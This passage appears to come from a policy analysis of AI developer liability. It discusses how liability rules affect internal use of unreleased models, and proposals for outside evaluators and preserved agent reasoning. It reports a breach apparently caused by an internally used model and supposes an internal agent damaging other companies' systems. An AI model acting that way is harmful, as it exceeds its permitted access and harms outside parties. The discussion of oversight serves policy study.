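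OpenAI's changes after July do not fit neatly into either category. Within weeks, it introduced stricter controls on its testing systems and said that some of these controls would slow its research. No court had ruled by then, and the Hawley-Murphy bill did not yet exist. Embarrassment, fear of regulation, concern about further break-ins and possible lawsuits could all have contributed.

Companies' reports to investors are poor evidence of how much liability affects their decisions. Microsoft's annual report for 2018 warned that problems with AI could lead to reputational harm or liability, and the following year the company invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Companies have good reason to list every serious risk, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. A warning therefore shows that a company's lawyers have considered liability, but not that the company has changed a product because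 of it.

### Internal use without release

A developer that cancels a release can still use the model internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. It can also use the computing power that would have served customers for this work. The most capable models are often unreleased, so internal use shifts risk towards more capable models, whereas a move to open-weight models currently shifts it towards less capable ones.

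Suppose selling a model would earn its developer 60 but bring expected legal costs of 70, so the developer does not sell it. Using the model internally is worth 30 to the developer and causes expected harm of 50 to outsiders. If developers are liable only for harm from products on the market, the developer will keep using the model internally, at a net loss to society of 20. Extending liability to the 50 in harm from internal use would give the developer a reason to make that use safer or stop it.

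The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was one that OpenAI used only internally, so this concern is not just theoretical. Courts can reach the company more easily than a foreign developer because it is in the country and has assets. But a law that applies when a company sells or supplies a product may not cover internal use, while negligence and the Hawley-Murphy bill do not depend on a sale. Weil's proposal also covers internal use because he treats training an advanced system, as well as deploying it, as the risky activity, as he explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

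Problems with an internal model are harder to detect than problems with a released product, which thousands of customers and researchers can examine. If an internal model damages another company's systems, the victim may never learn whose model it was. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, recommended to the Senate that outside evaluators work inside AI companies during development and internal use, and that developers preserve the written reasoning their agents produce. Those records would help engineers notice a problem before an agent reached anyone else's systems, and would help a victim prove a claim if the engineers failed to act on it.
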